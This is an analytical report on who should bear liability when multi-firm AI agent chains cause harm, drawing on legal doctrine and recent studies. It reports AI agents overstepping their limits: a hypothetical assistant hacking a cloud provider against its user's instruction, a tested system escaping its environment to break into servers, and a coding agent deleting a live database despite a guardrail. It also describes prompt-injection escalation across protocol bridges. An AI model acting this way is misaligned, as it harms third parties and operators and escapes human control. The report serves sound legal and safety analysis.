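# Who Should Pay When a Chain of AI Agent Actions Causes Harm: Model Developer, Tool Provider or Deployer

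## Who is in an agent chain and what the law asks of each

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps toward a goal and carries them out by calling tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company database. An agent usually involves several firms: one trained the model, others run the tools, another combined the parts into a product, and yet another may offer that product to its customers. An agent cannot pay for a loss it causes because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Either one or more of the people and firms involved pay for the loss, or the victim bears it.

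Courts have had few chances to decide which. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, was already facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents when the article appeared. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology business, concluded that contract, negligence and other existing doctrines can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (Society for Computers and Law, 2026). The two views are compatible, because the doctrines exist but how a court would apply them to a whole chain of firms is still mostly guesswork.

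### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request to run a tool with particular inputs, for instance to list the files in a folder. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final reply. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

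The model only produces text, and other software, often from another firm, turns that text into an action. This matters for liability, as does the fact that the prompt comes from several sources. In Codex, the model supplier's server contributes the system message, which carries the most weight; the agent program contributes the tool list and further instructions; the user adds the request; and every tool result is then added. A bad step can therefore trace back to words from any of them. Protection is also patchy. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer), but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

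### Who the actors are and what each can see

In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened a working group of more than twenty members of the legal community. They came from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The membership list includes no consumer organisation. The resulting discussion paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), sorts the parties involved with an agent into seven roles. This report calls the paper's "tooling provider" the tool provider.

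| Actor | What it controls | What it does not control or cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains and supplies the language model | Training data and methods, safety tests, built-in limits on output, permitted uses | How customers adapt the model, instruct it and use it |
| Tool provider: supplies something the agent can call | The tool's code and security, who may call it and how often | When an agent will call the tool, and for what purpose |
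| Platform provider: runs a platform for building agents | Terms of use, the models and applications it hosts, platform security | What agent a customer builds, and how anyone uses it |
| System provider: builds the agent | Choice of tools, order of steps, standing instructions, approval features | How far the deployer relies on the agent; the quality of the deployer's data |
| Deployer: puts the agent to work in its business | Permissions to read, write or delete; the use case; human oversight | Design flaws in the system; outages in outside tools |
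| End user: gives the agent its tasks | Goals, instructions, approvals at the points where the agent asks | The same design flaws and outages |
| Third party: has no part in running the agent | Almost nothing, beyond complaining or suing | The whole chain |

These are archetypes, as IMDA says, and one firm often fills several roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty prominent agents as of the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent is near the extreme where one firm does everything, since OpenAI supplies the model, builds the agent around it and can see where it runs. HubSpot's Breeze agents are nearer the other extreme, where the work is divided. HubSpot provides templates and draws on OpenAI's models, and a business customer fills in the templates and sets the triggers. The index describes the result as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor the customer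 fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Nearly all thirty agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so the same few developers supply the models in most chains, whoever the deployer is.

Some of the limits on visibility in the table are deliberate. Twenty of the thirty agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One of its design principles is that a tool server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, the program that runs the agent. This is sensible for privacy and security, but it means that a tool provider may receive an instruction to click on a given spot without knowing what the click is for.

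The model developer may not know its customer's business, but in an arrangement like Codex its servers receive the full prompt, including earlier messages and tool results, at every turn of the loop. So when the developer of a hosted model "cannot see" what is happening, the reason is often that it does not look or has agreed not to keep the data. IMDA points out that a developer can cut off a customer who uses its model through an online interface, but not one who has downloaded the model.

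Third parties have the least information, and a victim may not know that an agent was involved or whose it was. For 21 of the thirty agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six were set up to make their web traffic look like an ordinary person's.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no party has the complete picture, so placing all the obligations on one makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model shape the setting in which harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able. The business that finally uses the agent understands its own purposes but may know nothing of the model's limits. The argument is about regulators'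 rules and applies only partly to damages, because a firm that must pay for a risk has a reason to find out about it.

### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's group tested its ideas on a hypothetical case. Company Y offers the public a personal assistant agent that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Y's terms of use permit daily errands such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal activity. They also state that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does.

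Alice, the user, is fairly careful with the assistant. She gives it a secure link to a document, hosted by the cloud provider Z, that contains her name, telephone number and credit card details. The card has a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly said otherwise. Her examples are making a purchase or opening sensitive data she has not already authorised.

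One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, as its customer agreement allows, so the assistant cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, despite Z's industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. The assistant also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves.

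The reasoning text that the model generated before the break-in described it as a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's consent, but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full. Such text does not reliably reflect how a model arrived at its output, so it is weaker evidence than its resemblance to a confession suggests. Z and the strangers want compensation.

The model developer in this story supplied a model trained in computer use, and the tool provider supplied the browser layer that carries out each click. Y is the system provider and also the deployer, because it offers the assistant to customers. The group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer, since she set goals and limits, but decided to keep her as an end user. The browser tool worked as designed, executing the actions the model selected. It is harder to rule out a fault in the model, since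 it departed from Alice's instruction. Yet the group accepted that every actor in the chain might have taken reasonable care without preventing the break-in.

The case is less far-fetched than it may have seemed in May 2026. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its systems had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information it needed for a task. The system was being tested, not working for a customer, but the pattern is much the same.

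### The legal terms, applied to Alice's case

Z's most obvious claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care owed to the victim. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reduces negligence to a duty, a failure to meet the standard of care, and foreseeable harm as a result, so the claim fails if any of these is missing.

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to be careful toward a particular person or class of people. Y deals directly with Alice, but it is disputable whether Y owes a duty to Z or to strangers whose files were on Z's servers. Singapore courts look for a sufficiently close relationship, and a duty to everyone an agent might reach would be almost a duty to the whole world. *Breach* means falling below the standard that the duty sets. Y would be in breach if a careful firm would have tested the assistant for this kind of behaviour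 and Y did not.

*Causation* requires that the breach caused the loss. Even if Alice had worded her instruction badly, her wording would not have caused the loss if the model would have overridden a perfect instruction too. *Remoteness* then excludes losses of a type that no reasonable person would have foreseen at the time of the breach. Y can argue that identity theft is not a foreseeable result of using software that books restaurants. The unusual way the harm came about helps Y less, because courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it happened.

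Under *strict liability*, Z would not have to prove that Y was careless, and Y could not escape liability by showing that it had tested its agent thoroughly. Z would still have to show that the agent caused the loss and, under some versions of the rule, that the agent was defective.

The remaining terms concern what happens when more than one party is liable. Suppose Z has lost $100,000, and a court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to Y and 40 percent to the model developer. Under *several liability*, each pays only its own share, so Z collects $60,000 from Y and $40,000 from the developer. If Y is bankrupt, Z does not recover the $60,000. *Joint and several liability* lets Z collect the whole $100,000 from either of them. If Z takes it all from the developer, the developer can claim $60,000 from Y as *contribution*, but bears that loss if Y cannot pay. An *indemnity* is a promise,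 usually in a contract, to cover another party's losses or legal costs. If Y had given the developer a broad enough indemnity when it bought access to the model, the developer could reclaim the full $100,000 from Y, including the $40,000 that the court had attributed to the developer.

### Why Y's terms do not bind Z

A contract binds people because they consent to it, so ordinarily only the parties can enforce it or owe anything under it. Lawyers call this rule *privity*. Y's statement that users remain responsible for the agent is part of its contract with Alice. Z and the strangers never agreed to it, so Y cannot use it against them as a promise not to sue. The rule also limits what victims can do. If the model developer promised Y that the model would follow instructions, Z cannot sue on that promise.

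Such terms can still matter to outsiders despite privity. IMDA records the argument that a disclaimer like Y's may affect whether Y owed a duty of care, or how far that duty extended. Z does have a contract with its own customer, Alice, so it may have a claim against her, although she may have the least money and the least control over the software of anyone in the example.

### What a good rule would do, and for whom

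The members of IMDA's group agreed on four aims for judging a liability rule. Accountability means placing the loss on those who took on an obligation or were at fault. Compensation means restoring victims, as far as money can, to their position before the harm. Deterrence means that the prospect of paying should discourage harmful conduct and encourage careful deployment. The fourth aim, innovation, has to be balanced against the other three, because a rule that is too burdensome can lead firms to hold back useful products.

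The group did not rank the four, and they conflict in Alice's case. If every firm took reasonable care, nobody is accountable in the ordinary sense, but somebody must still pay Z if Z is to be compensated. Leaving the loss with Z and the strangers protects the firms that build agents, but it puts the burden on people who had no say in how this agent worked.

Who must pay the victim is a separate question from who bears the cost in the end. *FutureProof* (2026), a summary of the UK statement by the law firm Mills & Reeve, gives the example of a hospital trust that is liable to a patient for harm involving an AI system. The trust may seek contribution from the system's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Y might likewise pay Z the whole $100,000, recover part of it from the model developer, and pass the rest on to Alice and its other subscribers through a higher price.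 Once Y has paid, Z has no stake in how the cost is shared, but how much the model developer stands to save by training a safer model depends on it.

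## How sound components combine into a harmful workflow

The lawyers who worked through Alice's case in Singapore accepted that every firm in the chain might have taken reasonable care without preventing the break-in. How often this happens affects who pays. A court can hold the maker of a faulty component liable, but when no component is faulty, it may hold nobody liable, or whichever firm was closest to the damage. Harm that comes from combining components that each pass their own tests is usually called *composition failure*.

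Security engineers knew about composition failures decades before anyone built a language model. There is little evidence on how often these failures happen in ordinary business use.

### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal model of the idea, in which an agent is a set of capabilities, meaning things it can do or information it can get. A rule adds a further capability only when all of the rule's conditions hold at once. The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is A plus every capability that can be reached by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing from a chosen list of forbidden capabilities.

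Suppose a family uses two assistants from different firms. One can read the family's private calendar, which shows when everyone is away (capability *c*). The other can post on a public neighbourhood page (*p*). The forbidden capability, *f*, is telling strangers when the house will be empty, and the only rule is that *c* and *p* together give *f*. Then:

- cl({c}) = {c}, so the calendar assistant is safe alone.
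- cl({p}) = {p}, so the posting assistant is safe alone.
- cl({c, p}) = {c, p, f}, so the pair is unsafe once they share what they have.

The theorem is only that two safe sets *can* have an unsafe union, so one example proves it. The example needs a rule with at least two conditions, because if every rule had a single condition, pooling would let the assistants reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone.

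The theorem assumes that a capability, once gained, stays available, that everyone knows the rules, that a rule always takes effect when its conditions hold, and that somebody set the forbidden list beforehand. Real agents fit these assumptions only loosely. A permission can expire, and an agent that could post the family's holiday dates usually won't. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have long studied how an intruder combines two modest permissions into a large one.

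Spera also writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". This is partly right, because testing the calendar assistant alone will not reveal what the posting assistant might do with its output. It is also misleading, because a designer who knows about the dangerous pair can prevent the harm by changing either assistant. If the posting assistant asks the family before it publishes, that adds a third condition to the rule, and the two original capabilities no longer suffice. This matters more than the theorem for deciding who should pay, because several firms may each have been able to prevent the same harm.

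Joint conditions are common in agents' work. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint condition in 42.6 percent of them. These conditions can be harmless. In Spera's example, an agent needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often joint conditions lead to accidents.

### What happened when researchers combined the parts

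The largest formal search so far covers protocols, the shared formats through which agents call tools and hand work to one another. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the published rules of five protocols into formal models and joined the models in pairs through a "bridge", the software that carries content from one protocol to another. They wrote security obligations for each of the eight joined models, such as that no agent should end up with more authority than it received. A model checker, a program that explores possible sequences of steps, then searched for a short sequence that would break each obligation, and found one for 30 of the 43 obligations.

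Their main case joins the Model Context Protocol with the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), through which agents delegate tasks. It runs as follows:

1. A tool returns text in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, and nothing cleans it.
2. The bridge passes the text on as part of a task for a coordinating agent, which manages others.
3. The coordinating agent's delegation then gives another agent more authority than its original grant. A2A sets no limit on passing authority along.
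4. Each protocol's records cover only its own side. The bridge sits outside both, so no complete audit trail of the increase exists.

The extra authority appears only at the boundary between the two protocols, so a check on either one alone would reveal a weakness but not this consequence of it. The missing trail also makes it harder for a victim to trace the failure to its source, although tracing methods are a separate subject.

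However, I would not call the two parts sound. The Model Context Protocol's specification requires servers to clean tool output, but when Zheng and colleagues sent five hidden instructions through the official software kit, all five came out unaltered. This is an ordinary failure to follow a written rule, whereas A2A had no corresponding rule. The combined result has also been shown only in a model, because the tests on running software covered the two gaps separately.

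*CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a preliminary study of combining publicly available skills that had each passed a security scan. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The study used 60 requests that each needed several skills, and ran every request once with all the named skills and once with only one of them, keeping the model, permissions and task the same. Runs with all the skills broke the task's policy in 41 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for runs with a single skill. The agent completed 55 tasks in each condition, so checking only whether the work got done would not have revealed the difference.

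A violation here meant that protected information reached the wrong recipient, a stored record changed without authority, or an unauthorised program started. Violations commonly arose when one skill produced an assessment that the agent then treated as an approval. The comparison shows that the combination mattered, but this is partly by construction, because removing one of two necessary parts has to stop the harm. The number of skills was not itself the problem. In the same study, the violation rate fell from 31.9 percent to 26.4 percent when the researchers added randomly chosen harmless skills to a larger collection.

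Neither study includes observations of an agent changing in normal use. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A harness is the software around a model, including its memory, standing instructions, skills and tools, and some harnesses now update themselves from experience. In the paper's illustration, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a separate update to the agent's memory adds a bank account to those the group may use. Each update is harmless on its own, but together they give Bob access to the account. The problem is the same as in the family calendar example, except that time passes between the two steps.

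The researchers used updates that established self-improvement methods had generated, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, they ran four versions of the agent, one with neither update, two with one update each, and one with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the first three versions were safe and the updates left the agent able to do its task. They then looked for violations that appeared only in the version with both updates. For triples, they ran all eight versions and required the seven with fewer than three updates to pass.

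| Benchmark | Failures with two updates | Failures only with all three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few eligible triples |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 18 cases in the right-hand column are more troubling for anyone relying on testing, because a careful engineer could have tested every update and every pair of updates, found nothing wrong, and still shipped an unsafe agent.

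The numbers warrant caution. The banking results come from 60 variants of one refund calculation and a pool of eleven updates, so the 22 failures are hardly independent. In Agent Security Bench, the new tool came from the benchmark's own attack scenarios with the attacker's instruction removed, and some tools had names like "InvestmentDiversionTool". A model's output also varies from run to run, so chance lapses could account for some of a rate as low as half a percent. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by inspecting the tool calls in each failure as well as the safety label.

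### How far this speaks for ordinary use

A search for counterexamples tests whether a failure is possible, and one counterexample is enough to show that it is. The researchers chose the obligations and gave the attacker considerable powers, so 30 broken obligations out of 43 doesn't mean that a business joining two protocols has a 70 percent chance of trouble. They state that their results are not estimates of prevalence. Likewise, the figure of 41 out of 60 comes from requests written to set off a suspected conflict, and people at work don't normally name the exact skills that will conflict.

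The update experiments avoid both problems, but their rates differ roughly tenfold between benchmarks. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues also say they don't estimate prevalence. Estimating the real frequency would require logs from ordinary deployments, including all the runs in which nothing went wrong, and none of these studies has them. News reports can't replace those logs. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes one such loss to a specific mistake with folder links, which sounds like an ordinary bug.

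Adversarial results are still relevant to ordinary use, because agents that read the open web will encounter text that somebody planted. That person is a wrongdoer, but victims can rarely find them, let alone collect from them, so the loss still falls on the firms in the chain.

### Whether anyone can find the failure beforehand

There are two obstacles to finding these failures in advance, and the more practical one is the number of combinations to check. Zhang and colleagues divide a harness into three kinds of component. If each kind has *n* stored versions that might be used, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations across kinds. Ten versions of each produce 1,300 combinations. A hundred produce 1,030,000, and one more update adds 10,200. Testing only the versions that coexist today is not enough either, because a dangerous pair may coexist for months before a task uses both.

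The other obstacle is that, even in principle, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. If memory and running time are limited, as they are in practice, safety can be determined, but this can take an impossibly long time in the worst case.

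Testing can still be useful despite this result. The result covers all conceivable agents, but a business runs a particular one and can restrict its options. For example, an agent cannot delete anything with credentials that do not permit deletion. The two obstacles do rule out a general certificate of safety for components that buyers may combine as they like.

Checking at the moment of action works better than checking in advance. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a map of which stored components might interact and examines a combination only when all its components become active. It cut two-update failures from 22 to 2 on the banking tasks and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench, while examining between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Examining every action worked slightly better but added 80 to 140 seconds.

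Such a monitor needs access to the memory, the instructions and the tools together, which suggests that the firm operating the harness should run it. A tool provider that receives only isolated calls could not do so, however careful it was.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway, the cloud company involved, published its own account. The two accounts agree on most of what happened.

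The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a mismatch in its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found on a developer's machine. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. One call to Railway's programming interface removed the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. According to Crane's post, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, the deletion took nine seconds. His most recent other backup was three months old.

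Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog that its interface had worked as usual, verifying the caller's identity and then running the requested operation. Any automated script would have got the same result. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface had no such delay.

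| Firm | What it supplied | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model | Reliable obedience to an instruction not to destroy things unasked |
| Cursor | The coding agent | A barrier outside the model that would have stopped the call |
| Railway | The cloud storage and its interface | An undo period, a confirmation step, and tokens limited to particular operations |
| PocketOS | The task, and the machine that held the token | Safe storage of the token; a recent backup kept elsewhere |

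Any one of the four safeguards would probably have prevented the loss or made it small. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane held his three suppliers responsible, while many readers online answered that it was entirely his own fault. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* largely agrees with those readers, arguing that a company with such a powerful key must guard it. But the article also supplies some of the best evidence for the other side. Even Railway's narrowest type of token allowed any operation within one environment, so a key made for changing web addresses in the live system could also delete that system's data. PocketOS could have hidden the key better, but it could not have obtained one with suitably limited permissions.

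Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions through the interface. It has also promised to reconsider how finely customers can restrict tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The undo period supports the objection to Spera's stronger claim. The harm required four contributions, but Railway made the same sequence reversible by changing one component, with no control over the other three.

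### Whether "no component misbehaved" is a fact about the components

The PocketOS case is hard to classify as purely a composition failure because the agent had been told not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. By that standard, the model misbehaved. But an informed buyer expects a language model to follow instructions nearly always, not without exception, so perhaps it performed within its normal range and the mistake was relying on an instruction where a technical block was needed.

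The same goes for Railway. Its interface carried out valid requests, as programmers have long expected such interfaces to do, but it didn't meet the higher standard already in place on Railway's own website.

Which call went out, with which token, and what the interface returned are matters of fact. Whether a component "misbehaved" depends on these facts and on what people were entitled to expect of it. The protocol study by Zheng and colleagues accounts for those expectations by classifying failed checks according to the specification's wording. A failed check is a breach if the specification says software *must* do something, a gap in following recommendations if it says only *should*, and a design gap if it doesn't address the matter. Failing to clean tool output therefore counts as a breach of the Model Context Protocol, while unlimited delegation in A2A does not count as a breach, although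 the attack in the study's main case requires both.

If courts adopted suppliers' specifications as the test, a firm could avoid blame by promising very little. A demanding enough specification, on the other hand, would turn any composition failure into a component failure. The calendar assistant, for example, would be defective if its maker had promised never to release holiday dates to software that can publish them. But its maker may not have known that the family also used a posting assistant, and it seems unreasonable to expect a firm to guard against a combination it could not detect or foresee. Without that limit, whether a chain counted as faultless would depend only on how the specifications were worded.

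Often nobody has set an expectation. Zheng and colleagues also compiled 35 records of who is supposed to be responsible for which control in four of the protocols. Only one security control had both a named owner and software that enforced it. They found no specification that named an owner for the bridges between protocols. A court faced with harm at one of these bridges would have no written standard to apply and would have to decide whether one of the firms had a duty to test the combination.

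## The case for dividing the loss by fault under existing tort law

Judges often decide cases that no written standard covers. English courts ruled on what counted as careful driving long before the first Highway Code appeared in 1931. Supporters of dividing agent losses by fault think courts can treat a poorly secured bridge between two protocols the same way, by asking what a reasonable firm would have done. Only firms whose carelessness contributed to the harm would pay, each covering a share of the loss.

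IMDA reports that most of the lawyers in the Singapore working group thought the common law, chiefly contract and negligence, can deal with many agent cases, though courts may have to adapt it. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. He thinks the existing rules need "careful recalibration" and is skeptical of claims that a new technology needs a new legal regime.

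The PocketOS deletion shows why dividing the loss by fault is appealing. Four firms each lacked a safeguard that would probably have prevented the loss or kept it small. A rule that names one payer in advance picks one of them before anyone knows the facts. A court applying negligence can weigh the conduct of all four, as well as the victim's own carelessness. If a court put 40 percent of the fault on PocketOS for leaving a powerful token unsecured, then in most places PocketOS could still claim the other 60 percent of its loss, unless a contract said otherwise.

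Courts also have a rough way to decide what a reasonable firm would have spent. Herbosch points to the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. A firm is careless if it skipped a precaution whose cost, *B*, was lower than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose Y, the maker of Alice's assistant, could have prevented a break-in by adding an approval screen that costs $50,000 a year. If the break-in had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss was $100,000 a year, more than the cost of the screen, so Y was careless to leave it out. If the chance was only 0.2 percent, the expected loss was $20,000 and Y was not careless. Nobody knows the probability *P* this precisely for an agent, but the same is true of most things courts judge under this test.

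IMDA cites *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's highest court, as evidence that the common law adapts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut it off from outside market prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the trades were binding. The majority judged whether B2C2 had known of a mistake by what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. This approach transfers poorly to agents because the trading program followed fixed rules, whereas the people who build an agent on a language model may never have considered the step it takes.

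Herbosch also supports only part of the case for fault-based liability. He would apply negligence to users who understand a system's risks and use it recklessly. For developers, he relies on product liability and would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, for which a firm is liable however careful it was.

### When one loss has several causes

A victim must show that a defendant's carelessness caused the loss. Much of this is easier to show than it looks, even when a chain of firms is involved.

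Under the ordinary test, carelessness is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened but for that carelessness. If Railway had offered an undo period for deletions through its interface, PocketOS would have lost very little, so the missing undo period is a but-for cause. The same reasoning applies to the badly stored token. A loss can have any number of but-for causes, and a firm does not escape liability just because someone else's carelessness was also necessary.

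So the but-for test works for causes that are sufficient only together. In the example of the family whose holiday dates leaked, one assistant read the calendar and another posted publicly. The leak required both actions, so each is a but-for cause. Most composition failures have this structure, and the difficulty is in establishing that anyone was careless.

Causation is harder to establish when each cause would have been enough alone. In the textbook example, two people carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. Courts generally treat each fire as a cause rather than let both people off. The same problem would arise if two of an agent's tools leaked the same password through separate mistakes.

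A less obvious version matters more for agents, because engineers protect them with layers of safeguards. Suppose the model developer should have trained the model to mark risky steps, and Y's software should have held marked steps until Alice approved them. The model marks nothing, and Y never built the hold. Fixing only one of these failures would have changed nothing, because Y's software would have ignored a mark, and a hold would have had no mark to trigger it.

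| | Safeguards that each work alone | Safeguards that work only as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm takes care | Harm | Harm |
| One firm takes care | No harm | Harm |
| Both firms take care | No harm | No harm |
| But-for causes | Both omissions | Neither omission |

Suppose two firms each omit a precaution, and both precautions were needed to prevent the harm. Lawyers know this problem from the case of a mechanic who fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who never tries to use them, and they disagree about who is liable. Treating the two omissions like two fires, either of which would have burned down the same house alone, would make both firms liable. That seems right, since otherwise each firm could escape liability because the other was also careless.

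Once a court has decided whose carelessness counts as a cause, it has to decide how much of the loss each party caused. Some losses can be divided by cause. Z's servers were already down for maintenance when Alice's assistant broke in, so the break-in caused only the extra hours of downtime. Lawyers call a loss that can't be divided this way *indivisible*. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines ran into a man's lake and killed his fish. Nobody could tell which company had killed which fish, and the Texas Supreme Court allowed him to claim the whole loss from either. Identity theft after the break-in is also indivisible, because no part of it can be attributed to the model alone or to Y's software alone. Many American states now let the victim collect only a share of the loss from each defendant, which also affects how much firms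 spend on safety.

The most famous case helping a victim who could not prove causation is *Summers v. Tice*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948. Two men hunting quail fired carelessly toward a third, and a pellet that could have come from either gun struck him in the eye. The court shifted the burden of proof, so each hunter had to show that the pellet was not his. If neither could, both were liable.

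An agent chain can produce this situation. A tool provider could carelessly pass on a hidden instruction to break into Z's servers, and Y could carelessly tell the assistant to complete every booking at any cost, when only one of these set off the break-in. If no surviving record shows which, Z is in the same position as the injured hunter. But *Summers* helps a victim who has already proved that every defendant was careless and lacks only proof of which one caused the injury. If no firm was careless, shifting the burden of proof on causation does not help the victim, because a firm that was one of the causes still owes nothing in negligence. And in the typical composition failure, every firm's contribution is known to have mattered.

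Herbosch suggests borrowing another device, *loss of chance*, from medical cases. When a doctor carelessly withholds a treatment that works only some of the time, some courts award the patient the full loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. If proper testing would have had a 40 percent chance of catching the assistant's behaviour and Z lost $100,000, Y would owe $40,000. The usual standard requires Z to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, so Z would get nothing at 40 percent and the full $100,000 at 60 percent. The proportional award seems more sensible for software whose behaviour varies from run to run, but it still requires that somebody was careless about the testing.

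### Negligence in Alice's case

Z and the strangers whose documents leaked must first establish that they were owed a duty of care. The members of IMDA's group agreed that harm to them was foreseeable in fact, but had doubts about how close the relationship was. Some argued that control can make it close enough, because a firm that decides how and where an agent runs ought to have its likely victims in mind. Another argument was that firms release agents for large-scale use, and people already expect those firms to keep patching weaknesses. Neither argument establishes where the duty would end. Courts in England and many American states are also slower to recognise a duty when the loss is purely financial, as much of the damage from an office agent can be.

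If a duty exists, the next question is whether it was breached. The group considered what each actor controlled and what care that control could have required on the night of the booking. The right-hand column below shows how each actor could answer a claim of breach if it had taken that care.

| Actor | Care the group thought might be expected | The actor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions; block illegal or harmful acts; disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation | Present methods leave some failures, and it disclosed them |
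| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The tool carried out every click correctly, for an authorised user |
| Y, as system provider and deployer | Test for disobedience and illegal acts; add safeguards if results are poor; build approval features; disclose remaining risks | It did these things, and the tests never produced a break-in |
| Alice | Tell the assistant to ask first; perhaps watch it work | She did tell it, and staying up to watch defeats the purpose |
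| Z | Industry-standard security; perhaps barriers against automated visitors | It had the security, and the other barriers are not yet customary |

The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", which she seems to meet easily. Each firm's control helps establish what it could have done, but is much less useful for deciding how much it should have done. The group admitted that it was hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable. Some members would have made the model developer responsible only for general risks, such as data leaks and susceptibility to hostile prompts, and left the risks of each use to the firms further along the chain. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should do more.

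That disagreement matters less here. A tendency to override an instruction to ask before acting would be dangerous in a bank, a hospital or a travel agency, so the developer is responsible for it even on the narrower view. But the developer may already have done what current methods allow.

### How much of the harm someone must foresee

When an agent does something bizarre, its maker will naturally argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The strength of that defence depends on exactly what was unforeseeable.

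IMDA's paper distinguishes between the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it came about. Whether it was foreseeable that somebody might get hurt matters for whether a duty exists. Remoteness depends on whether the type of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury, was foreseeable, and generally not on whether the manner was. The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked a lamp into it and suffered burns in an explosion. Nobody expected an explosion, but the harm was not too remote because a burn from a paraffin lamp was foreseeable.

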